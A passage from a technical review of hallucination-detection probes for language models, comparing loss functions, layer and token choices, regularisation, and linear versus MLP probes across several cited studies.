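The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so every token contributes to the corrections at first. Starting with the span-maximum term would work poorly because it corrects only the top-scoring token in each span, and an untrained probe could easily give "in" a higher score than "02". Later in training, the span-maximum term focuses the corrections on the most informative token. The researchers borrowed this gradual shift from work on classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

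When ω reaches 1, the loss no longer includes background tokens, so it doesn't directly penalize high scores on them. This does no harm in Obeso and colleagues' main tests, which score only the marked entities. But a system that highlights suspicious words anywhere in a text, without marked entities, may need to keep a penalty on background tokens until the end of training.

The loss fits the data and the scoring rule well, and probes trained with it perform well. But Obeso and colleagues report no experiment that removes the tenfold weight, the span-maximum term or the gradual shift, so their results don't show how much each one helps.

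### The KL penalty for LoRA probes

To keep a LoRA probe from changing what the model writes, Obeso and colleagues add a second loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

The strength λ lies between 0 and 1. Their preferred penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the modified model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. It is zero if the probabilities are the same. If training changed the probabilities of two possible tokens from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, the divergence would be about 0.02.

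They compared this with an ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the training text. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the modified model's answer to the original's, so 50% means GPT-4.1 judged the answers equally good overall.

| Probe and penalty | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
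|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language modelling, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language modelling, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The strong KL penalty raised the win rate from 35.9% to 52.8%, but the weak one didn't improve it. The language-modelling penalty was less predictable, and raising λ from 0.01 to 0.5 slightly increased the KL divergence. Obeso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a model can get better at predicting the training text while moving away from its original behaviour.

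Most of their experiments, including the one that gave the AUROC of 0.894 in their main results for this model, used the language-modelling penalty with λ = 0.01. At that setting, the modified model won only 34% of comparisons with the original. So the main results slightly overstate how well a LoRA probe detects hallucinations when it also has to leave the model's writing intact.

The right λ depends on how people use the probe. The penalty is important if the modified model generates the answers, but it serves little purpose if that model only processes answers the original model has already generated, because changes to the modified model's own output then don't matter.

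### A four-part loss and its ablation

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, did test the parts of their loss. They used the LongFact labels from the entity study to train probes on Qwen2.5-7B, mainly small MLPs. Their loss adds four terms:

total loss = focal + a × span + b × sparsity + c × KL

The researchers have to choose the weights a, b and c. The focal term applies to individual tokens. The span term softens the span maximum by averaging the scores in a span, with more weight on higher scores. In the first worked example of a linear probe, "born" had a raw score of −1.0 before the sigmoid and "02" had 1.0. If each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its raw score, "02" gets 88% of the weight and the combined score is 0.76, compared with a plain average of 0 and a maximum of 1.0. Unlike the maximum, the weighted average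 lets every token in the span receive some correction.

The sparsity term discourages the probe from giving high scores to many tokens at once, so that it flags only a few places. The KL term has the same purpose as in a LoRA probe. Liang and Wang also ignore the labels of spans that contain a token to which the language model assigned an extremely low probability, to make training more stable. This step may discard useful examples, because invented details are often improbable.

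An ablation is an experiment that removes one component at a time. Liang and Wang report these changes:

| Term removed | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Focal | −0.372 | −0.441 |
| Sparsity | −0.057 | −0.139 |
| KL | −0.023 | −0.055 |
| Span | −0.013 | −0.171 |

Of the four loss terms, only the focal term trains the probe on labels that mark which individual tokens are hallucinated. Removing it takes away most of the supervision, so the steep drop in performance is unsurprising and doesn't show that focal loss is better than cross-entropy. Testing that would mean replacing the focal term with ordinary or weighted cross-entropy and keeping the other terms.

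The span term has little effect on AUROC but a large effect on recall, which can happen because AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates. If removing the term lowered recall by 0.171 only over a range of false positive rates 8 percentage points wide, AUROC would fall by about 0.014. A system that can tolerate 10% false positives would lose far more recall than that, so someone who chose the loss by AUROC alone might drop the term that mattered most in use.

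The KL result is puzzling because Liang and Wang say they froze the language model and trained only the probe. If so, the model's output probabilities can't change, the KL term is always zero, and removing it should make no difference. They also describe the term as a constraint on LoRA adapters, so some experiments may have changed the language model. If none did, the 0.023 drop in AUROC is variation between training runs, and the 0.013 drop from removing the span term could be too.

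The AUROC figures may be wrong. In all eight of the paper's main probe results, the AUROC equals the accuracy to four decimal places. The AUROCs also fit poorly with the recall figures. On LongFact, the MLP probe has a recall of 70% at a 10% false positive rate and an AUROC of 0.953. For both to be right, recall would have to average at least 98% over all higher false positive rates. The AUROC column may contain accuracy instead, and the ablation may have the same error. The recall figures are probably more reliable, and by that measure the span term is the second most important.

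### Dealing with spans outside the loss

A probe can also treat tokens separately during training and account for spans later. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) trains an MLP with cross-entropy, weighted by the ratio of correct to hallucinated tokens. The MLP's input is based on how each token's hidden state changes when the model can see the source documents. *CORTEX* then smooths the scores on the assumption that neighbouring tokens usually share a label.

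The strength of the smoothing depends only on the assumed probability that the next token has the same label as the current one. Furumai and colleagues set this probability to 0.993 to find hallucinated tokens, but to 0.930 to decide whether an answer contains any hallucination, which they judge by its highest token score. These settings correspond to average runs of about 143 and 14 tokens with the same label. So even with the same probe and data, the best setting can depend on whether the user wants to score tokens or answers.

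Strong smoothing suits long spans but can hide a one-token error such as "02". If that token has a raw score of 0.99 and its neighbours have scores near 0.01, smoothing with the 0.930 setting reduces its score to about 0.36, while the 0.993 setting reduces it to less than 0.01. Labels on whole sentences, as in one of the two datasets that Furumai and colleagues used, wouldn't reveal this problem.

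Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, uses two probes. The first finds names, dates and other specific claims that might be false, and the second classifies each claim as a whole. The second probe doesn't have to learn to ignore background words, because the first has already removed most of them. But it can't catch an error in a claim that the first probe missed.

### Simpler losses for whole answers

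A probe that gives one score per answer avoids most of these difficulties. Mrykhin and Malykh train their linear probes with plain cross-entropy. Rathmayr and colleagues also use cross-entropy, but weight the classes so that hallucinated and correct responses have equal total weight. At the 35% base rate of their test set, each hallucinated response would count about 1.9 times as much as a correct one, compared with 99 times in the token example. The label also covers exactly the text that the probe scores, so the loss doesn't need a span term.

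Class weights still have to match the data. Only 9.3% of GPT-4's responses in the same test set are hallucinated, so a probe trained on responses like these would need to weight hallucinated responses nearly 10 times as heavily as the others. Readers also can't tell from a score for a whole answer which detail is wrong.

Some researchers use much more complicated losses for whole answers. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, combine the following:

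- **Cross-entropy and focal loss**, as described above.
- **An asymmetric loss**, which treats easy examples differently depending on their label.
- **A contrastive loss**, which pulls the representations of answers with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart.
- **Label smoothing**, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values, such as 0.05 and 0.95.

MultiHaluDet reaches an AUROC of at least 0.98 on English versions of HaluEval and TriviaQA, but this is little evidence about the effect of its loss. Alvi and colleagues removed parts of the detector's architecture one at a time, which lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11, but they didn't remove any part of the loss. Their TriviaQA data pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, so it lacks the imbalance that focal loss is meant to correct. The right answers come from the dataset and the wrong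 ones from a small language model, so differences in style may also make them easier to tell apart.

Adding loss terms together can also cancel out their benefits. In the 1,000-token example, focal loss reduced the correct tokens' share of the loss from 87% to 9%. Adding cross-entropy and focal loss with equal weights would raise that share to 80%, because the cross-entropy values are much larger.

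### Which terms does a new task need?

A researcher can justify some loss terms by looking at the task before training. Counting the labels shows whether hallucinations are rare enough to need class weights. Reading a sample of spans shows whether they include harmless words, which would justify a span-maximum term. A KL penalty makes sense if training changes the model that writes the text.

The case for a sparsity term is weaker because it depends on the assumption that errors are few and confined to small parts of the text. That is reasonable for a mostly accurate biography with a wrong date, but not for an entirely invented answer. The asymmetric and contrastive losses and label smoothing in MultiHaluDet may help hallucination probes, but no experiment described here isolates their effect.

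Even a term that helps on a new task may need a different weight, because the weight's effect depends on how many tokens it applies to. With the tenfold weight on entity tokens, 100 entity tokens in a 1,000-token text have 53% of the total weight. Their share falls to 17% if the text has only 20 entity tokens, and rises to 87% in a dense list of references with 400.

Liang and Wang's ablation shows only whether each loss term helped alongside the other terms, with one set of weights and data. It doesn't show that the same weights would work for medical advice or summaries. The safest approach is to start with class-weighted cross-entropy, add one term at a time, and compare the probes on held-out examples from the new task. The comparison should include recall at the false positive rate that users will accept, since a change in the loss can affect recall much more than it affects AUROC.

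## Why do the best layer, token position and regularisation change?

The best settings change because tasks differ in which hidden states contain signs of a mistake and in how many labelled examples the probe has. The exact layer usually matters less than the other two settings. Choosing a layer a few away from the best one often lowers AUROC by about 0.01, while a poor token position or poor regularisation can lower it by 0.1.

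### The best layer depends on the text

Mrykhin and Malykh compared layers in three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They probed once before the model answered and once after. The table gives the median best depth, where 0 is the start of the model and 1 is the final layer:

| Dataset | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.69 |
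| MedQA | 0.83 | 0.89 |

In a 36-layer model, the median best layer after the answer would be about layer 25 for TriviaQA and layer 32 for MedQA. The answer format may explain some of the difference. The MedQA prompt asked for only an option's letter, which means something different in every question, so the model may link the letter to its meaning only late in processing. But Mrykhin and Malykh didn't test this, and each median covers only three models. One of them, Qwen3 0.6B, did no better than guessing on MedQA, so its best layer there is close to random.

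They suggest counting layers from the end instead. For probes applied after the answer, the median best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three models, even though the largest model has more than twice as many layers as the smallest. This helps when the model changes but not when the task does, because the best layer ranged from 3 to 15 layers from the end across datasets.

Other researchers have chosen quite different depths. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested every layer of three models. Their datasets supply both factual and hallucinated answers, so the models read the answers instead of writing them. The best layer for Qwen2.5-7B was 18 of 28 on all three datasets, while the best layer for Mistral-7B was 14 or 16, depending on the dataset.

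In Rathmayr and colleagues' Grounding Probe, the observer reads the source passages, the question and the finished response as one text. The researchers average the hidden states of only the response tokens, because the other tokens are the same for faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passages. They then rescale each entry of the averaged vector to the same mean and spread, reduce the vector to 512 numbers, and fit a linear probe on RAGTruth's training responses. The observer needs only the text, so one probe can score responses from any generator.

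On the RAGTruth test set, Rathmayr and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 with probes on the hidden states of four observer models. Asking the same models whether a response was unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728. The best layers for the probes were 50% to 58% of the way through the models, and using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078.

Four studies used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

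| Study | What the probe scores | Depth | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Supplied answers, at the last token | 38–44% | Tried every layer |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Whole responses, averaged over tokens | 50% | Tried seven layers in the second half |
| Liang and Wang | Single tokens | 69% | Searched a few layers |
| Obeso and colleagues | Single tokens in long answers | 95% | Fixed it in advance |

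The studies differ in too many ways to show that the task alone changed which layer worked best. Two of the depths may not be the best for their own task. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the earliest layer they tried, so an earlier one might do better, and Obeso and colleagues used a fixed rule to set the depth at 95%.

### How much the layer matters

Lee and colleagues compared simple rules with the best layer on each dataset. The table gives AUROC averaged over their three models. FaithDial is a dataset of conversations based on supplied facts.

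| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| Three quarters | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 |
| Best | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 |

The middle layer came within 0.016 of the best on every dataset. A bad choice mattered more on some datasets than on others, with the worst rule losing 0.085 on TruthfulQA but only 0.025 on HaluEval dialogue.

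Scores also change slowly from one layer to the next. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93, and the best scored 0.943. Some of the changes in which layer is best are therefore probably due to chance. On a held-out set of 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014. Testing two layers on the same answers cancels part of that error, but a gap of 0.005 between neighbouring layers could still easily reverse on a new sample.

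One way to handle this is to combine probes from several layers. Lee and colleagues' method, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation, which uses each part of the training data in turn as the test set. It then fits a separate probe at each of the top five layers and averages their probabilities. Mean AUROC was 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer. The gain is tiny, but the method doesn't depend on finding the exact best layer.

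### Rules for choosing a layer

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven rules for choosing which layer a small MLP probe should use. The most obvious rule is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples. Most of the others use the geometry of the hidden states or the gradients, which are the corrections that training makes to the probe.

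Their own rule relies on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. To estimate it, they find each example's nearest and second-nearest neighbours at a given layer and divide the second distance by the first. If the hidden states fill d dimensions, then

chance that the ratio exceeds x = x^(−d)

The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 2 for points along a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions, so ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension.

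Intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again near the end. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first peak reflects the meaning of the text and the second reflects the wording the model needs to predict the next token. Their rule, FEPoID, chooses the layer at the first peak, but skips that peak if the dimension then climbs steadily to a higher value over the next few layers.

The table gives mean AUROC for four of the rules. Question answering covers five datasets and summaries cover two.

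| Rule | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest held-out loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Most consistent gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

A poor rule can lower AUROC substantially, as choosing by gradient consistency did on questions with Llama, where the drop was 0.12. But FEPoID barely beat choosing by held-out loss on questions, and with the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B it did slightly worse (0.706 against 0.711). Its advantage on summaries was larger, at 0.02 and 0.06. Part of the reason may be that the loss also penalises badly scaled probabilities, while AUROC depends only on the ranking. Choosing the layer by held-out AUROC, as *LUMOS* does, would avoid that mismatch, but it wasn't among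 the seven rules.

Evaluating every layer seems practical, although Wang and colleagues say it takes too much computation. In their own timings, training and checking a probe at all 32 layers took about 30 seconds, compared with about 10 for FEPoID. Lee and colleagues also needed about 30 seconds to score every layer with 5,000 examples. FEPoID needs no labels to choose the layer, which could help when labels are scarce, but the number of layers it looks ahead still has to be set. That number was seven in most experiments and three for the 1B model.

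### Is a Bayesian search worth it?

Liang and Wang use a more elaborate method, Bayesian optimisation, which tries to find the best layer without testing them all:

1. Pick three layers at random, train a probe at each, and measure recall at 10% false positives.
2. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the result at every layer and how uncertain each prediction is. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby layers give similar results.
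3. Calculate the expected improvement of each layer. This is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero.
4. Train a probe at the layer with the highest expected improvement, and update the surrogate with the result. Do this five times.

Suppose the best recall so far is 0.71. The surrogate predicts 0.70 for one layer, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.68 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvement is about 0.0008 for the first layer and 0.0084 for the second, so the search tries the second layer because its prediction, though lower, is much less certain.

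The search tests at most eight layers. A full sweep of a 28-layer model fits 20 more probes and finds the layer with the best held-out score. If the hidden states are already on disk and each fit takes a second, the search saves 20 seconds. Random choice would also do well, because eight layers picked at random from 28 have an 84% chance of including one of the five best, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the top five are nearly equal. Liang and Wang's experiments don't compare the search with random choice or a full sweep. They prove that the search eventually finds the best layer, but the proof assumes unlimited steps and a different rule for picking the next layer.

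A search makes more sense when each test takes a lot of time or storage. A LoRA probe requires training through the language model, which can take hours. Token-level probes also need far more storage. For 25,000 answers of 500 tokens each, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 100 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number, or more than 3 terabytes for all 32 layers. Even then, a sweep on a sample of the answers might be enough.

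Liang and Wang's search also uses a questionable objective, which rewards recall and subtracts a penalty for damage to the language model. They don't measure the damage, but calculate the penalty from how well a layer separates true from hallucinated text. A frozen language model isn't damaged, so the penalty only lowers the scores of layers that separate the two kinds of text well.

Liang and Wang report that the best layer for Qwen2.5-7B is layer 29, which can't be right as stated because the model has only 28 layers. They may have counted the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, as layer 1. That would make the final layer the best, which fits poorly with their conclusion that middle-to-late layers work best and with the layers that Lee and colleagues and Rathmayr and colleagues chose for the same model. The number could also be a typing error. In Liang and Wang's search,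 the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B was layer 22, well before layer 30, where their default rule of 95% depth would have put the probe.

### Which tokens to use

For whole responses, Rathmayr and colleagues found that the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of layer. They compared the average over the response with two single token positions from earlier research. The AUROCs below come from cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, so they aren't comparable with the test scores above.

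| Hidden state | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response, chosen layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Average over the response, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last response token, its best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token, its best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

The average did best in all 28 combinations of layer and observer, by at least 0.070. With each at its best layer, the average beat the second-last token by 0.100 to 0.123. Even at the final layer, the average beat the second-last token at that token's best layer.

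An unsupported statement can appear anywhere in a long response, and the hidden state near the end may retain little trace of it. An average includes every token. For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states is the same as averaging the tokens' raw scores:

w·(average of h) + b = average of (w·h + b)

Averaging with this formula can hide a short mistake. Suppose a 200-token response has one wrong token with a raw score of 1.0, and every other token has a raw score of −1.0. The average is −0.99, which gives a probability of 0.27, the same to two decimal places as a response with no mistake. Averaging works only if mistakes cover many tokens or also change the hidden states of the tokens around them. A probe meant to catch a single wrong date needs scores for individual tokens.

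The last prompt token comes before the response, so a probe on it can't distinguish faithful from hallucinated responses to the same prompt. Its score of 0.52 is still surprisingly low. The share of hallucinated responses in the RAGTruth test set ranges from 18% to 64% between types of task, and the type is identifiable from the prompt. If the training responses have a similar imbalance, a probe should score higher just by recognising the task. Rathmayr and colleagues don't explain the low score.

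Short answers can need a different token position. In Wang and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the models could generate up to 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, but Llama often continued to the limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, Llama answered the Ozark Mountains and then kept repeating itself. In another case, its later text contradicted its first answer. The hidden state at the last token then reflects the extra text as well as the answer.

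Wang and colleagues therefore cut each answer at the end of its first sentence and probed the last token that remained. With FEPoID choosing the layer, mean AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral. Cutting the answers also helped methods without a probe. For Llama, a measure of overlap in wording between sampled answers improved from 0.620 to 0.819. So the best position can change between models, even on the same questions, because models differ in when they stop generating.

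The first-sentence rule would make little sense for a long biography because it would ignore nearly all the claims. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which the last token worked better than an average, but those studies were about general-purpose text representations. Rathmayr and colleagues' result is more relevant to long responses based on sources.

### How regularisation prevents overfitting

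For linear probes, the usual form of regularisation minimises

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (total cross-entropy)

A smaller C makes large weights more costly relative to mistakes, so it means stronger regularisation. A common software default is C = 1.0.

Without the penalty, a probe that separates its training examples perfectly could always lower its loss by doubling its weights, which pushes every probability closer to its label. A probe on a long hidden state can separate them by chance, because with 5,120 weights it can fit almost any set of labels on 5,120 examples, even random ones. Hidden states from Qwen2.5 14B have 5,120 values, so RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses provide only about three examples per weight.

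Rathmayr and colleagues' results show the overfitting clearly. At full width and C = 1.0, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training responses but 0.801 on the test set. It had learned accidental features of the training responses that didn't recur. The table compares test AUROC at full width with a version reduced to 512 numbers:

| Observer | Length of hidden state | Full width, C = 1.0 | 512 components |
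|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.786 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.801 | 0.894 |

The reduction uses principal components, the directions in which the training hidden states vary most. Keeping the top 512 leaves the probe with 513 numbers to fit instead of up to 5,121. The gap between training and test AUROC, which had ranged from 0.087 to 0.202, fell to about 0.01. The smallest observer appeared best with weak regularisation but was worst with 512 components. Poor regularisation can therefore also lead a researcher to choose the wrong model.

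Reducing the width isn't essential. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on the full hidden state, using only the training responses to choose among 11 values of C. Test AUROC rose to between 0.886 and 0.900, slightly better than with 512 components. They still used the components because the gain was below the 0.015 margin they had set in advance and the reduced probe doesn't require a search for C. The exact number of components made little difference, changing AUROC by at most 0.007 between 256 and 1,024 components.

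Strong regularisation also helped in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Lowering C from 1.0 to 0.001 raised mean AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, 0.001 was the best value on all three datasets, so the best setting sometimes carries over between datasets. But those datasets all had more than 4,000 examples, and the best approach changed when labels were scarce. A probe limited to three directions beat the full-width probe with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but did worse with 500 or more.

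The effect of C also depends on the amount of data. The cross-entropy is a sum over all examples, so with a tenth of the data, the same C gives the data a tenth of the influence relative to the penalty. This makes the regularisation stronger. A smaller dataset does need stronger regularisation, but the increase won't generally be the right size, so a value of C tuned on 15,000 responses may be wrong for 500.

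Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so it can select directions along which the hidden states vary a lot but that have nothing to do with hallucination. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues' probes reached 0.795 with the top five principal components and 0.925 with the top 100, compared with 0.940 at full width. Five directions chosen using the labels reached 0.926. A width of 512 worked well on RAGTruth, but it could lose useful information on another task.

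Default regularisation can also make linear probes look worse than they are. Mrykhin and Malykh left C at its default of 1.0 for their linear probes, and AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.821 with the smallest model to 0.704 with the largest. Overfitting could explain some of this drop, because larger models have longer hidden states. If so, the gains that Mrykhin and Malykh report for trainable prompt embeddings may partly reflect an undertuned linear probe. But each model wrote its own answers, so the probes were not tested on the same data, and on MedQA results were better with the larger models.

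### ReDeEP's settings don't transfer to Dolly

ReDeEP provides the clearest example of settings that fail on another dataset. *ReDeEP* (2024) defines two measurements for each token:

- **The context score** measures how similar the token's hidden state is to those of the source tokens that an attention head focuses on. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.
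- **The knowledge score** measures how much a layer's feed-forward block, which is thought to store facts from training, changes the model's prediction of the next token.

The hallucination score is then

α × (sum of knowledge scores over chosen layers) − β × (sum of context scores over chosen heads)

A high score means the model relied heavily on its stored knowledge and little on the source. Someone has to choose the heads, the layers, α and β. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so these choices can easily overfit to one dataset. The paper selects layers whose knowledge scores correlate strongly with hallucination labels, so the method depends on labelled data even though it doesn't train a classifier in the usual sense.

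Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on Dolly with Llama 3 8B. Switching from Dolly's settings to RAGTruth's lowered AUROC from 0.62 to 0.50 and the correlation between the score and the labels from 0.21 to −0.02. Recall alone would not have shown this failure. It was 87% with both settings, but only because the threshold was so low that ReDeEP flagged most responses. The reported F1 scores imply that 44% of its flags were right with the Dolly settings and 39% with the RAGTruth settings.

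The reverse transfer lowered the score on RAGTruth by only 0.03. This may be because hallucination rates in RAGTruth differ so much between types of task that a probe can rank responses fairly well just by separating the tasks, which wouldn't help on Dolly.

### Tuning the settings together

Layer, token position and regularisation interact, so tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. The best layer for the last token may not be the best for an average over tokens, and a layer can look poor because the probe overfits there. Trying every combination of 32 layers, three positions and 11 values of the regularisation parameter C takes 1,056 fits. If each fit takes a second, the search takes about 18 minutes once the hidden states are on disk.

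Trying many combinations on the same held-out examples makes the winner look better than it is, because some combinations score well by luck. The effect can be small when the test set is large. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. To estimate the bias for their final detector, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on one half of the responses and tested it on the other half. Scores on the first half overstated AUROC by only 0.002. With 100 held-out examples, luck would affect the result much more, so the final score should come from examples that weren't used to choose the settings.

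Some settings, such as numerical precision, don't need a search but must be the same in training and use. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their observers at a different precision from the one used in training, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

The labels also need to match the task, and a larger set of mismatched labels is a poor substitute. Rathmayr and colleagues trained full-width probes on 100,000 to 428,619 trivia-style answers. These answers came without source text, and a program had labelled them by word overlap. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.642 to 0.723, while full-width probes trained on RAGTruth's own 15,090 responses scored 0.786 to 0.851, even at the default C. The two sets also used different layers and numerical precision, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

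## Does a larger or non-linear probe need less tuning?

A larger probe usually has more settings to tune. Replacing a linear probe with an MLP on the same hidden state rarely raises AUROC by more than 0.01 if the linear probe is well regularised. Probes that use many hidden states at once, or that change the hidden states, often raise AUROC by several hundredths, but they take much longer to train.

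### When could a non-linear probe help?

The simplest MLP probe has one extra layer:

p = sigmoid(v·max(0, Wh + c) + b)

Here W is a table of weights that produces many weighted sums of the hidden state h instead of one, and c holds a bias for each sum. The probe replaces negative sums with zero and combines the results using the weights v. As an entry of h increases, the score can therefore rise over one range and fall over another, which is impossible with a linear probe. But for a hidden state with 4,096 entries, an MLP with layers of 256 and 64 units has more than a million numbers to fit, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

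Whether the flexibility helps depends on how the hidden states of correct and hallucinated text differ. Suppose one entry follows a bell curve in correct text, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If hallucinated text has the same spread but a mean of 2, and both kinds of text are equally common, the log-odds of hallucination for a value h are

h²/2 − (h − 2)²/2 = 2h − 2

The squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, so a linear probe is the best possible, with an AUROC of 0.92. A linear probe is also the best possible for hidden states with thousands of entries if both kinds of text have bell-shaped distributions with the same spreads and correlations.

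Now suppose hallucinated text has a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 3. The log-odds become (4/9)h² − ln 3, so the best rule flags values above 1.57 or below −1.57. A non-linear probe could reach an AUROC of 0.80 here, while a linear probe would do no better than guessing.

### Liang and Wang's MLP results

Liang and Wang argue that linear probes miss non-linear patterns in the hidden states. In their most striking result, an MLP raised the reported AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.834 to 0.922. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and the last two columns use each probe's own threshold.

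| Test set | Probe | Reported AUROC and accuracy | Recall at 10% false positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Linear | 0.902 | 0.689 | 0.883 | 0.528 |
| LongFact | MLP | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.890 | 0.572 |
| Augmented LongFact | Linear | 0.889 | 0.610 | 0.304 | 0.580 |
| Augmented LongFact | MLP | 0.940 | 0.640 | 0.483 | 0.078 |
| HealthBench | Linear | 0.965 | 0.735 | 0.396 | 0.380 |
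| HealthBench | MLP | 0.955 | 0.770 | 0.323 | 0.490 |
| TriviaQA | Linear | 0.834 | 0.173 | 0.118 | 0.326 |
| TriviaQA | MLP | 0.922 | 0.689 | 0.389 | 0.448 |

AUROC and accuracy share a column because they are identical in every row. The HealthBench figures strengthen the suspicion that the shared number is accuracy. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of tokens that are hallucinated, and the figures for both probes give 2.9%. On LongFact, the same calculation gives 18% for one probe and 9% for the other, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

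Hallucinations are so rare on HealthBench that a probe that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.971, higher than both the linear probe and the MLP. The linear probe's higher accuracy than the MLP there mostly reflects fewer false alarms, and the MLP caught more hallucinations at a 10% false positive rate. On augmented LongFact, the MLP caught only 8% of hallucinated tokens at its own threshold but could catch 64% at a 10% false positive rate, so it ranked the tokens reasonably well but needed a new threshold.

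Recall at 10% false positives is a better basis for comparison. By that measure, the MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.01 to 0.04 on three test sets, but by 0.52 on TriviaQA. The MLP's TriviaQA figure matches the linear probe's LongFact figure to four decimal places, which could be a copying error. The MLP still seems to have been better on TriviaQA. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 45% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct ones, compared with 33% and 14% for the linear probe.

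But that linear probe was unusually weak. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe caught 76% of wrong TriviaQA answers from the same generator, Llama 3.1 8B, at a 10% false positive rate. Their training data included trivia. Liang and Wang describe training only on LongFact, and they used Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states. The large gain may therefore reflect how well Liang and Wang's two probes worked on unfamiliar text more than a non-linear pattern in trivia answers.

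### Direct comparisons on the same hidden states

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports almost no difference between linear and MLP probes across three models and four datasets. Their AUROCs differed by no more than 0.01 in all 12 comparisons, and by no more than 0.005 in 10 of them. Each dataset had only 400 items, with 280 used for training and 80 for testing, so the study could have missed a small advantage or given the MLP too little data to show one.

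The linear and MLP probes differed more in accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 than in AUROC. On a set of simple true and false statements, both probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 1.00, but accuracy was 93% for the linear probe and 99% for the MLP. The linear probe ranked the statements almost perfectly, so it would have needed only a different threshold to be more accurate.

Lee and colleagues had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples per dataset and found an even smaller difference between linear and non-linear probes. An MLP with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of a regularised linear probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

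Their comparison of regularisation strengths also included an MLP, which looked better than the linear probe only when the linear probe had weak regularisation. These were the average AUROCs at the best layer of instruction-tuned models:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, default regularisation (C = 1.0) | 0.935 |
| MLP | 0.950 |
| Linear, strong regularisation (C = 0.001) | 0.957 |

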